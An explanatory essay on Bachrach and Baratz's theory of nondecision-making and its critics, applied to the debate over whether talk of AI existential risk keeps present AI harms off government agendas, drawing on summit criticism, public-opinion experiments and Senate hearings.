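# Bachrach and Baratz on nondecision-making, and which AI risks reach the agenda

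## What Bachrach and Baratz argued

Critics disagree about which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) governments neglect. Some say that talk of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, keeps governments from dealing with present harms, the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, deepfakes, lost jobs or injury to vulnerable users. Others say that existential risk is kept off the agenda, either because present harms take its place or because the companies that would pay for safety rules keep it off.

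Both charges are about an agenda. An agenda is the set of issues that a named body, such as a legislature, a summit, a court or a company board, is considering for decision. A danger can get public attention, such as years of newspaper coverage, without reaching any agenda. An influential theory of how issues fail to reach an agenda comes from Peter Bachrach, a political scientist, and Morton Baratz, an economist, then at Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that people exercise power when they make decisions and also when they keep issues from coming up for decision. They called the second nondecision-making. According to David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the article became the most cited of those that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005.

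### Hunter's Atlanta and Dahl's New Haven

The article entered a debate over who runs American cities. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had started it in 1953 with *Community Power Structure*, a study of Atlanta under the name "Regional City". G. William Domhoff describes Hunter's method in *Atlanta*, an essay that defends him. Hunter collected the names of 175 leaders from business, government, civic groups and local society, asked 14 well-informed residents to pick the most important, and kept the 40 who got the most votes. He interviewed 27 of them. He found that the people at the top were mostly owners, executives and corporate lawyers who lived in the same neighborhood and sat on one another's boards. New policies tended to start in their conversations over lunch or at a club, and the public heard about them only after these men had more or less settled them.

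Hunter also asked leaders to name the city's two biggest issues. Of the 26 who answered, 23 named a business association's plan for growth. Black leaders named schools and housing. Hunter doubted that power in a city of Atlanta's size formed a single pyramid, and he wrote of several overlapping business cliques, but readers took the book to describe a small ruling group.

Political scientists who called themselves pluralists rejected both Hunter's method and his conclusion. They argued that a reputation for power doesn't prove that someone has it, and that Hunter had not followed any public decision through to see who won. Robert Dahl did so in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). He looked at who got proposals adopted and who blocked the proposals of others in urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office. Different people prevailed in different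 areas, so Dahl concluded that New Haven had no ruling elite and that power there was dispersed.

Clarence Stone (2006), in a commentary on Bachrach and Baratz's article, calls their position a third way. They agreed with the pluralists that sociologists such as Hunter had assumed what they needed to show, namely that every community has a power structure, that it stays stable over time, and that people reputed to be powerful really are. But they argued that the pluralists had made the same kind of mistake, because studying only decisions also settles part of the answer in advance.

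### The second face of power

Everyone in the debate would agree that A exercises power over B by taking part in a decision that harms B. Bachrach and Baratz argued that A can also exercise power over B by putting the same effort into strengthening values and institutional habits that confine politics to issues "comparatively innocuous to A". If A succeeds, B cannot in practice raise anything whose outcome might seriously hurt A. A researcher who studies decisions will find nothing to record in this second case.

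A may do this openly, as members of Congress do when they fight over whether to close a debate. But Bachrach and Baratz add in a footnote to *Two Faces of Power* that the maneuver, at its most successful, involves no decision on any specific issue. The theory therefore predicts the least evidence where this kind of power works best, which makes the theory hard to test.

Their main illustration is a professor with a grievance. As Bachrach and Baratz tell the story, the professor dislikes a long-standing policy in which some colleagues have a strong interest, and resolves in private to attack it at the next faculty meeting. When the moment comes, the professor sits silent. They suggest three possible reasons:

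- The professor feared that colleagues would take the attack as disloyalty to the institution.
- Given what the other professors believed, the professor expected to be a minority of one.
- Given how the institution makes its rules, the professor concluded that any proposed remedy would sit on a shelf forever.

Bachrach and Baratz argued that there was a conflict even though the minutes of that meeting would show none, and that any person or group that "consciously or unconsciously" creates or reinforces barriers to airing such a conflict has power. They took their general term, the "mobilization of bias," from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that all political organization favors some kinds of conflict and suppresses others. The term refers to the values, rules and routines that have this effect.

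Dahl had already granted in a 1958 essay that an elite might shape opinion so thoroughly that a false consensus would hide any disagreement, but he insisted that the only satisfactory test was to examine a series of key decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that Dahl had no sound way of telling which decisions were key. He had required that a key issue involve real disagreement between two or more groups. People disagree about trivial things too, so a researcher using that rule could find "key" issues in almost any town and would probably find that no single group won them all. Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, proposed studying issues that people generally agree are significant. But that meant taking local opinion about importance at face value, much as Hunter had done with local opinion about power.

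Under Bachrach and Baratz's own rule, an issue is important if it challenges the dominant values or the established rules of the game, and unimportant otherwise. They admitted that such judgments cannot be wholly objective. A researcher has to decide which values are dominant before deciding which issues count, and two researchers with different politics may well decide differently. Their rule replaces one disputable choice with another, but it does make the choice explicit.

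They then applied this argument to New Haven. Dahl had wanted to know how much influence the city's "Notables", its social and business leaders, had over officials. By Dahl's own account, many of the Notables lived in the suburbs and so could not hold city office, and those in town mostly sent their children to private schools. They did not much care who won fights over nominations and public schools, so their absence from those fights shows little about their power. The one school question that affected them was the tax bill. They were strongly represented on the city's Board of Finance, but Dahl did not examine the Board's decisions on the education budget.

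Bachrach and Baratz agreed that urban redevelopment was a fairer test. Mayor Richard Lee had set up a Citizens Action Commission to oversee the program and filled it mainly with members of the business elite. Dahl reconstructed the important decisions from 1950 to 1958 and found that, except in a few trivial cases, the commission had never directly initiated, opposed, vetoed or altered a proposal put before it. He concluded that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz asked about the proposals that Lee never made because he expected the commission to fight them. Dahl himself had noticed that Lee was skilled at estimating what the commission would accept. If so, its record of agreement would look the same whether its members were powerless or so powerful that Lee proposed only what they would accept.

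This objection rests on the rule of anticipated reactions, which Baldwin traces to the political scientist Carl Friedrich in 1937. People shape their demands to what they expect others to accept, so influence can work without any visible act. The rule can also constrain an elite. Domhoff reports that Atlanta's business leaders often dropped a plan when they thought it would provoke resistance from voluntary associations or the general public, so by the same reasoning those groups had some power over the business leaders.

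The New Haven argument shows that Dahl's evidence fits two explanations, but not that the second is true. Bachrach and Baratz said they were not trying to refute Dahl's conclusion about the Notables, only to show that the evidence on schools and nominations did not support it. They name no proposal that Lee held back, an omission that Dahl's defenders later criticized. Baldwin adds that they attacked only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, the count of proposals made and vetoed, and that Dahl discusses nonissues and political myths at some length in the book. Dahl therefore did not overlook the subject, but his count still cannot include proposals that nobody made.

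The article ends with a different order of research:

1. Begin with the mobilization of bias in the institution: its dominant values, myths, political procedures and rules of the game.
2. Ask which people or groups, if any, gain from that bias and which, if any, it handicaps.
3. Examine how those who favor the status quo sustain the values and institutions that keep decisions to "safe" issues. The article's example of such an institution is the unanimity rule of the New York City Board of Estimate, which controlled the city's budget.
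4. Only then study who takes part in concrete decisions, as the pluralists do, using the earlier steps to separate key decisions from routine ones.

The "if any" in the second step means that a researcher who follows this order has to be ready to report that a bias favors nobody in particular.

### Power and its neighbors

The 1962 article uses the word "power" freely without quite defining it. Bachrach and Baratz defined it in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). Power, they argued, is a relation between people, so nobody can own it the way they own money. A has power over B when they conflict over values or a course of action, B complies with A's wishes, and B does so out of fear that A will otherwise take away something B values more than what B would gain by refusing. B must also understand what A wants, regard the threatened loss as a real loss, and believe that A would carry out the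 threat.

They test the definition on an armed sentry who orders an approaching man to halt or be shot. The man halts. If he halts because he fears the gun, the sentry has exercised power. But if he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have stopped for an unarmed one too, so the gun is not why he halted. A second man, a saboteur, rushes the gate and the sentry kills him. That is force, since the saboteur never complied. A third man wants to die and walks on so that the sentry will shoot him. Here, they say, the dead man held the power, because the sentry faced disgrace and prison for failing to fire. If the man at the gate is deaf or knows no English, the sentry has no power over him when he gives the order.

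To separate the neighboring concepts, Bachrach and Baratz imagine how white residents of a Southern town might respond to a court order to desegregate.

| Concept | What happens between A and B | In the Southern town |
|---|---|---|
| Power | B gives way for fear of a sanction | Officials fear a contempt charge; businessmen fear a boycott and lost profits |
| Authority | B finds the demand reasonable by B's own values | Moderates accept the ruling, or at least the court's right to make it |
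| Influence | B changes course without a threat and without being convinced by reasons | Some residents think the ruling wrong but follow people they respect |
| Manipulation | B goes along without noticing that anyone has made a demand | Most people conform with little awareness of the issue |
| Force | B refuses and A applies the sanction | Defiant officials go to jail |

In the text, Bachrach and Baratz treat manipulation as a kind of force and say that both involve a conflict of values, but their table of the Southern town lists manipulation as involving no such conflict. This inconsistency matters for nondecision-making because people who do not notice a demand made on them may have no grievance that a researcher could find.

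### When a grievance never becomes an issue

In their 1963 paper, Bachrach and Baratz then define a nondecision-making situation as one in which dominant values, accepted rules of the game, existing power relations among groups and the instruments of force, alone or together, effectively prevent certain grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. A latent issue is a grievance that has not become a question for decision.

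This differs from deciding not to act. A council that debates a factory's smoke and votes to leave the factory alone has made a decision, and so has a council that votes to put the matter off for a year. In a nondecision-making situation the smoke never comes before the council, because the mobilization of bias is enough to stop it. Bachrach and Baratz foresaw the obvious objection that nobody can observe a thing that did not happen. They answered that a researcher can observe the latent issue and the bias, and can study the effect of one on the other. (In 1970 they went further and redefined a nondecision as itself a kind of decision.)

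Bachrach and Baratz take their example from "Springdale", a rural town that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman described in *Small Town in Mass Society* (1958). The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet about them. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its affairs by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professional people like themselves. They also understood that the town's leaders, who upheld the bias "even if indirectly and unconsciously", could use authority, power and influence against them and often did. The administrators decided to stay silent, so nobody else in Springdale had made any decision about their complaints.

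Vidich and Bensman's case is better evidence than New Haven. They recorded an actual grievance, held by identifiable people, and could point to the customs that discouraged those people from voicing it. The New Haven example rests only on the possibility that Mayor Lee held back proposals.

The paper closes by predicting what happens when people succeed in pushing a suppressed issue into public view, as Black Southerners were then doing with their demands for equal treatment. The defenders of the existing order will probably use the bias "directly and consciously" against those who ask for redress. The conflict then moves into ordinary decision-making, where researchers can observe it, and the bias itself is in danger because people now have to defend it aloud. If an issue breaks through and nobody invokes the old values or rules against it, that counts against the claim that those values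 and rules had been suppressing it.

### A tension between the two papers

The two papers are not fully consistent. In the 1962 paper, Bachrach and Baratz say a group has power if it reinforces barriers to open conflict, even unconsciously. A footnote describes a form of domination in which those who dominate are unaware of it because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. In the 1963 paper, they say power requires a threat that the person who must comply perceives, believes and fears, as well as "clear communication" between that person and the one making the demand. It is hard to see how people could clearly communicate a demand they do not know they are making.

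The 1963 test is difficult to apply to the silent professor. Fear of a reputation for disloyalty is close to fear of a sanction, so the first explanation might pass the test if the professor's superiors had made the threat plain. Expecting to stand alone, or expecting the remedy to be shelved, involves no sanction. The professor may also have misjudged how others would react. The 1963 paper allows for this in a footnote on "misanticipated reactions", in which someone grudgingly conforms to another person's supposed wishes and later learns that the other person wanted something else or never meant to punish anyone.

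One can reconcile the papers by treating nondecision-making as broader than power. The 1963 definition of a nondecision-making situation includes values and rules as well as power relations and force, and Bachrach and Baratz suggest studying such situations with all their categories. On this reading, an institution's habits can keep a grievance off its agenda even if nobody has exercised power in the strict sense. But then the stronger claim from 1962, that whoever reinforces the barrier thereby has power, no longer follows.

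The difference affects how much a critic has to prove. A critic who says that a legislature's habits keep an AI risk from coming up needs to find people with the grievance and the habits that stop them from raising it. A critic who says that a company used power to keep the risk from coming up, in Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 sense, also needs to find someone who wanted to raise it but held back for fear of what the company would do.

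## How to show that an issue was kept off the agenda

To show that a group kept an issue off the agenda, a researcher has to explain why something did not happen. In 1963 Bachrach and Baratz answered that researchers can still observe the grievance and the bias that holds it back, but their critics thought this did not solve the hardest part. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event in a town there are endless alternatives that never occur, so a researcher has to choose which to study. In *Power*, first published in 1974, the social theorist Steven Lukes quotes Polsby's advice to choose outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted but did not get, rather than ones that only an outsider thinks important. Polsby added that if people pursue a goal openly, Dahl's method of following decisions has a reasonable chance of detecting it.

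The remaining dispute is over grievances that people hold but do not voice. The school administrators of Springdale meet Polsby's condition, since they wanted something and did not get it. But they never pursued it openly, so Dahl's method would have missed them.

Richard Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, called Bachrach and Baratz "neo-elitists" because he thought they were using new theory to defend Hunter's old conclusion. He invoked Karl Popper's rule that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. A believer in elite power can cite an elite's victory in a public fight as evidence, and if nobody fights the elite, can say that it used its power earlier and out of sight. The theory explains nothing unless some outcome would count against the elite's power.

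The critics also reread the book about Springdale, and Merelman noted that even the town's small, close-knit elite could not always stay in agreement. Raymond Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed to a Community Club whose members prodded the village board. When they gathered enough support for a measure, the board gave way to keep them from running rival candidates. The same kind of anticipated reaction that kept the town's school administrators quiet therefore also made its board yield. We can't tell from silence alone who has power over whom. In a Seattle study that Wolfinger also cites, most of the businessmen with the greatest reputation for power favored a law restricting union membership rules but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure lost.

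### Baltimore

Bachrach and Baratz accepted that they needed to give their critics some evidence. Their book *Power and Poverty* (1970) combines revised versions of the two articles with a study of antipoverty policy in Baltimore, where a major race riot broke out during their research. The book defines a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a "latent or manifest" challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. According to the passages Lukes quotes, such a decision may stifle a demand before anyone voices it, keep it hidden, or kill it before it reaches the body that could act on it. If all that fails, officials can still defeat the demand when they carry out the policy.

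The new definition made nondecisions easier to observe, because decisions leave traces. But it erased the distinction Bachrach and Baratz had drawn in 1963 between keeping an issue off the agenda and deciding against it. A council that hears a demand and votes it down has thwarted a manifest challenge, so by the 1970 definition it has made a nondecision. Wolfinger complained that a decision-maker now "perpetrates a non-decision every time he wins," which is fair to the wording. Frederick Frey, who belonged to neither camp, noticed in *Comment* (1971), his response to Wolfinger, that the book also contains a different definition, in which a nondecision is an attempt to prevent an issue from reaching the stage of decision. This definition fits the idea of an agenda much better. It excludes voting a demand down but includes a failed attempt to keep the demand from being decided.

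The Baltimore examples caused more trouble. Wolfinger's list of the nondecisions includes conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and even help for the poor from the city's most important business association. Bachrach and Baratz reasoned that the association's warm support for racial integration deepened the split between middle-class and militant Black residents, which weakened the militants.

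Officials can defuse a demand by refusing it, by granting a little of it, or by giving its spokesmen seats on a committee. But if appointing a conservative and appointing a liberal both count as suppression, the appointment can't be the evidence. A researcher would have to show what happened to the demand afterwards, for example that people who had been asking for control of a program settled for a seat on its advisory board.

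Wolfinger looked for evidence of this kind in the book and found little. Bachrach and Baratz had advised researchers to study the political and social views of everyone concerned, but they reported no such study. They had surveyed a sample of Baltimore residents but hardly used the results. They did not describe who in the city received public benefits and who bore the burdens. They wrote that direct questioning would be of little use, because the people involved might be unaware of what was going on, anxious to conceal it, or preoccupied with defeat. That may be true of some of them, but dismissing direct questioning is odd when the theory depends on people having grievances, because asking them is the obvious way to find out whether they do.

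Lukes, who was much more sympathetic to the theory, also found the Baltimore study thin, but for a different reason. He thought it covered only particular decisions by the mayor and business leaders to deflect Black residents' demands, and neglected how leaders' inactivity and the influence of political, industrial and educational institutions had long kept Black residents from even trying to enter city politics.

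### The size of New Haven's program

Wolfinger had observed Mayor Lee of New Haven and his main lieutenants at first hand, and he rejected the suggestion that Lee proposed only what the business-heavy Citizens Action Commission would accept. His best evidence was the size of the city's urban renewal program, which should have been modest if fear of the commission had kept Lee to timid plans. In 1966 the program came to $790.25 per resident, nearly fifteen times the mean of $53.51 for all cities and more than eight standard deviations above it. Such projects were also hard to start. At the end of 1963, 14 years after the federal program began, 29 percent of cities with between 100,000 and 250,000 people had none under way.

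These figures make it very hard to believe that the commission held down the scale of renewal, but they don't rule out an effect on its content. Business leaders may have wanted a large program, and even a large program can leave out whatever they would have fought. A dollar total doesn't show which proposals Lee dropped, if any. Finding those would require looking for things that other cities did with their renewal money and New Haven did not. Still, Wolfinger compared New Haven with other places, which Bachrach and Baratz had not done.

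### Covert control and general bias

In *Nondecisions and Power*, Geoffrey Debnam (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated covert control, in which somebody quietly stops a particular demand, with the mobilization of bias, which need not be aimed at anybody. A committee chairman who leaves a rival's proposal off the schedule exercises covert control. A rule that every proposal needs a unanimous vote is a bias, and it may frustrate the chairman as often as the rival. Debnam pointed out that the 1970 definition excludes any bias that works against the decision-makers themselves.

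He also argued that ordinary research on decisions could handle everything useful in the concept. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied that he contradicted himself by saying both that researchers could observe acts of this kind by studying decisions and that the acts were non-events nobody could observe. That is a good reply to his argument, but covert control and general bias still need different evidence. To prove covert control, a critic has to identify a person and something that person did or deliberately failed to do, whereas a bias may have no culprit and is proved by identifying a rule or habit and a pattern in its effects.

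In a footnote to the same reply, Bachrach and Baratz made a larger concession. Their 1970 book had held that a researcher who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree. They now suspected that their idea of "interest" was too narrow for a community in which nobody appears to dissent, even in private. They wrote that their error was perhaps to define interests subjectively, as what people take their own interests to be. They credited this criticism to Lukes and to Matthew Crenson, a political scientist who had studied air pollution.

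Lukes calls Dahl's view of power one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional, and he adds a third dimension, the power to shape what people want. He argues that the most effective way to use power is to prevent people from having grievances, by leading them to see their place as natural, unchangeable or even good. A researcher who finds no complaints may therefore be looking at power that has worked completely. It is hard to know what people would have wanted otherwise, and observers can easily substitute their own preferences. Lukes thinks indirect evidence can help. Outsiders often took India's lower castes to accept the caste hierarchy, but at various times Untouchables converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which preached equality and offered a way out. He grants that such evidence is never conclusive.

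Lukes also says that anyone who claims power was exercised must give good reason to think that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must show some means by which the powerful prevented them from doing so. Frey had similarly wanted researchers to use theory and comparison to work out which attempts at influence they should expect, and then to look for whatever stopped those attempts. This partly answers another of Wolfinger's objections, which Lukes quotes. Wolfinger had said that if people fail to act as a theory predicts, either somebody's power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and there is no way to tell which. Comparison can help, because if similar people do act as predicted where nobody has that power over them, the theory looks sound and power becomes a plausible explanation for the inaction in the original case.

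### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

Crenson tried this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), a study of why some American cities took up air pollution so much later than others. Lukes describes the book in detail. Crenson mainly compares two neighboring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clear its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organization.

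Crenson argued that U.S. Steel affected the air pollution issue in Gary at three stages. For a long time nobody raised it, because people anticipated how the company would react. Then attempts to raise it failed for several years. When the issue finally came up, largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, the company's presumed wishes shaped the ordinance. U.S. Steel seldom intervened, and Crenson concluded that its "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to suppress the issue. One campaigner recalled that company executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, and do nothing either way. "If only there had been a fight," he said, something might have come of it.

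Gary and East Chicago differed in both their companies and their parties, so comparing the two cities cannot show which difference mattered. Crenson therefore used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He found that differences in pollution or population could not by themselves explain how cities treated the issue. It tended to have less chance of reaching the agenda where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about dirty air. Strong parties generally lowered its chances too, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few specific favors to hand out. But where industry had a great reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Crenson's explanation was that the party could use the issue to bargain for industry's influence.

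Crenson also found that cities tended to ignore dirty air where business and industrial development was a local concern. He inferred that activists who promote one issue may drive others off the agenda. This is the closest thing to evidence in the early literature for the charge that one issue displaces another, but it is a correlation. A city short of jobs might neglect its air whether or not anyone was campaigning for development.

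The pluralists had attacked Hunter for relying on reputations, and Crenson relied on them too, but with better justification. Hunter used a reputation for power as a sign that someone had power, whereas Crenson claimed that the reputation itself frightened people off. If so, local leaders' opinions are the right thing to measure. Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but objected that he had reduced the 51 cities to "little more than statistical artifacts", and that his approach required an exact boundary between political and nonpolitical matters, which nobody could draw.

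A more damaging doubt concerns what Gary's residents wanted. Lukes finds it more than plausible that they would have preferred not to be poisoned, assuming they would not have lost their jobs in exchange for cleaner air. Edward Greer's *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (1974), a study of water pollution in Gary, gives some reason to question that assumption. Greer reports that City Hall avoided a quarrel with U.S. Steel over water partly because it feared the company would leave. He adds that the fear had an objective basis, because the cost of pollution equipment often contributed to decisions to close older mills. Residents who kept quiet about the smoke may have been weighing it against their wages.

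A city with several steel companies has less to fear from losing any one of them, so worry about jobs may be part of why a one-company town stayed silent. That explanation doesn't rescue the pluralist view, but it changes the charge against U.S. Steel. If the company encouraged the worry, it was using a threat. If it did not, the barrier was Gary's dependence on a single employer, and the company benefited from it.

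Greer's study also allows a comparison between air and water pollution that he does not draw himself. U.S. Steel had the same reputation in both cases, but the city treated the two issues differently. Gary had an air pollution ordinance by 1962, and the reforming mayor Richard Hatcher, who took office in 1968, made a serious effort to control the mill's smoke. Water pollution did not become a public issue until Hatcher's 1967 campaign, and the city then took no substantive action on it. Greer gives several reasons for the inaction on water besides fear of the company. For most of the period Hatcher lacked control of the Board of Health or a majority on the council, his aides gave water a low priority, and reformers put their energy into air. Gary also drew its drinking water from three miles out in Lake Michigan, while the mill's waste drifted toward Chicago's supply, and people complain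 less about a harm that falls mainly on somebody else.

### A five-part test

None of these authors gives a complete test for a claim that somebody kept an issue off an agenda. Each requirement below has a basis in their work, but they did not combine the requirements in this way.

1. Identifiable people hold the grievance. The Springdale school administrators did. A harm that only the researcher has noticed does not qualify, for Polsby's reason. This requirement excludes the cases that interested Lukes most, in which people never form a grievance, so the test will miss some real uses of power.
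2. A named body did not take the grievance up. The body matters because one may act while another does nothing. In 1970, as Greer reports, Indiana's Stream Pollution Control Board ordered U.S. Steel to stop discharging inadequately treated waste into the river at Gary. The city government had still done nothing of substance about it. A body that considers a demand and rejects it has made a decision, whatever the 1970 definition implies.
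3. There is an identifiable barrier, such as a voting rule, a shared value, a habit of the institution or fear of someone's reaction. The body's silence cannot serve as the barrier, because silence is what the barrier has to explain.
4. Someone gains from the barrier and helps sustain it. Gain alone is not enough, since people profit by accident from rules they had no part in. The person need not intend the effect, but Lukes adds a sensible limit: it must have been possible to find out about it. A drug company that fails to discover that its product is dangerous exercises power over its customers, he argues, but cigarette companies did not do so before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful.
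5. A comparison shows that the issue would otherwise have come up. It can be with another place, as with East Chicago, or with another period, or with a similar issue that did reach the same body.

Gary comes closest to passing, though for the early years, before anyone campaigned about the smoke, the evidence of a grievance is mostly the assumption that people dislike breathing it. Springdale has a clear grievance and a clear barrier, but no second town for comparison. New Haven fails at the start, because nobody has named a proposal that Lee held back.

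A claim that fails only the fourth requirement may still describe a real bias, but one that nobody in particular is responsible for. If only the comparison is missing, the claim may be true, but the body might have ignored the issue anyway.

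## The charge that existential risk displaces present harms

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", but that serious discussion of actual risks, and action to contain them, would be. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes both passages to dispute them. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute similarly complained that year that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people whom AI already affects.

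In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023), Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist, listed harms AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Meanwhile, they wrote, hundreds of industry leaders had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They accused corporate labs of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

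Hanna and Bender also argued that extinction is a fantasy, because language models do not understand the text they produce. That claim is separate from the charge of displacement, because whether a danger is real does not determine whether press coverage of it keeps other dangers off the agenda.

Later that year critics applied the charge to the AI Safety Summit, which the British government had called at Bletchley Park for November 1 and 2, 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organizations and individuals published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories included the Trades Union Congress, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and Mozilla. They called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation"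 about existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted it to deal with algorithms that fire workers, lenders that profile applicants by postcode, and predictive policing.

A very small number of civil society groups took part, according to ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization that criticized the guest list. Speaking for the organizers, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, had said that only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small, according to Verdict, a technology news site. The small venue explains the number of guests, but not why so few came from unions or groups that speak for people harmed by AI.

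### The charge in 2025 and 2026

Hanna and Bender expanded their argument in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. According to Wink's *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”* (2026), they argue that people who expect abundance from AI and people who expect catastrophe both overrate the technology. Bender repeated the charge to the BBC in May 2026, saying that companies tell the public to "look over here" and never mind environmental destruction and labor exploitation, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

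More critics took up the charge in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) made the charge in the title of an essay, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. In another essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he described extinction as a story that the AI industry itself had imposed.

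Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) likewise contrasts the havoc AI is already causing with a possible future catastrophe. It also suggests that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. If so, exaggeration causes present harms directly, whether or not it displaces anything from an agenda.

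### Four kinds of displacement

"Distraction" can mean at least four things, and Bachrach and Baratz's concept covers only some of them.

- **Attention.** Journalists and the public think about extinction and therefore think less about discrimination. This is ordinary competition between issues.
- **Money.** Governments and foundations pay for work on existential risk instead of work on present harms. A funder who compares two proposals and picks one has made a decision. It would be nondecision-making only if something stopped people from proposing the other.
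- **Invitations.** The organizers of a meeting leave out the people who would have raised present harms. This is nondecision-making if the meeting decides anything, because a procedure keeps a known grievance from coming up.
- **Framing.** Companies describe AI's dangers as a matter of future systems, so that lawmakers never consider rules for products already on sale. That too would be nondecision-making. But if lawmakers consider such rules and reject them, the companies have won an ordinary fight.

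The evidence on money is the thinnest. Hanna and Bender give no spending figures for either kind of risk. They complain that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or from academics with disproportionate industry funding, which could weaken research on both kinds of risk. To show displacement, someone would have to compare grants or agency budgets over time and find that work on present harms lost money as work on existential risk gained it.

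### Is attention fixed?

Critics who say existential risk distracts from present harms usually assume that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. But news about extinction may also attract readers who then learn about deepfakes, and the same measures may help with both risks. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for *TIME*, that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. The Bletchley signatories similarly wrote that tackling present issues would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

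The assumption is more plausible for an agenda than for public attention, because a two-day summit has a fixed number of hours, while people can worry about two things at once.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the assumption on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

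Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in the answers would come from content rather than style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the main estimated effects of the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale. The P values in brackets are adjusted for the number of tests; a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

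| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, scale 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, scale 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, scale 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, scale 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, scale 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
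| Impact of immediate risks, scale 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In Study 1, the headlines also raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In Study 3, participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate ones, whichever headlines they read. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of risk about the same.

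In one result that fits the critics' prediction, people in Study 2 who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The difference just missed the conventional threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051). It did not replicate in Study 3, where the estimate was slightly positive and far from significant. Study 3 was larger, which favors its result, but it recruited no Britons and so repeated only the American half of Study 2, which means an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

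Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about discrimination. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, since participants saw five headlines once. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas an official who sets a timetable has to choose. Above all, the experiments measure public concern and not what governments take up, so they test only competition for attention. Crenson's correlation between concern for development and neglect of dirty air did involve governments' agendas.

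### What legislators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She used Lukes's idea that the powerful can shape what people believe their interests are. She found that witnesses from the technology industry promoted three beliefs, which senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it according to American values.

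Leach argues that these beliefs pushed present harms aside. If she is right, talk about a speculative future did displace present harms, but much of it was about curing cancer and stopping climate change. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that the company's tools might one day help with both, but admitted that its current systems could not. Senators tended to repeat such hopes without that qualification.

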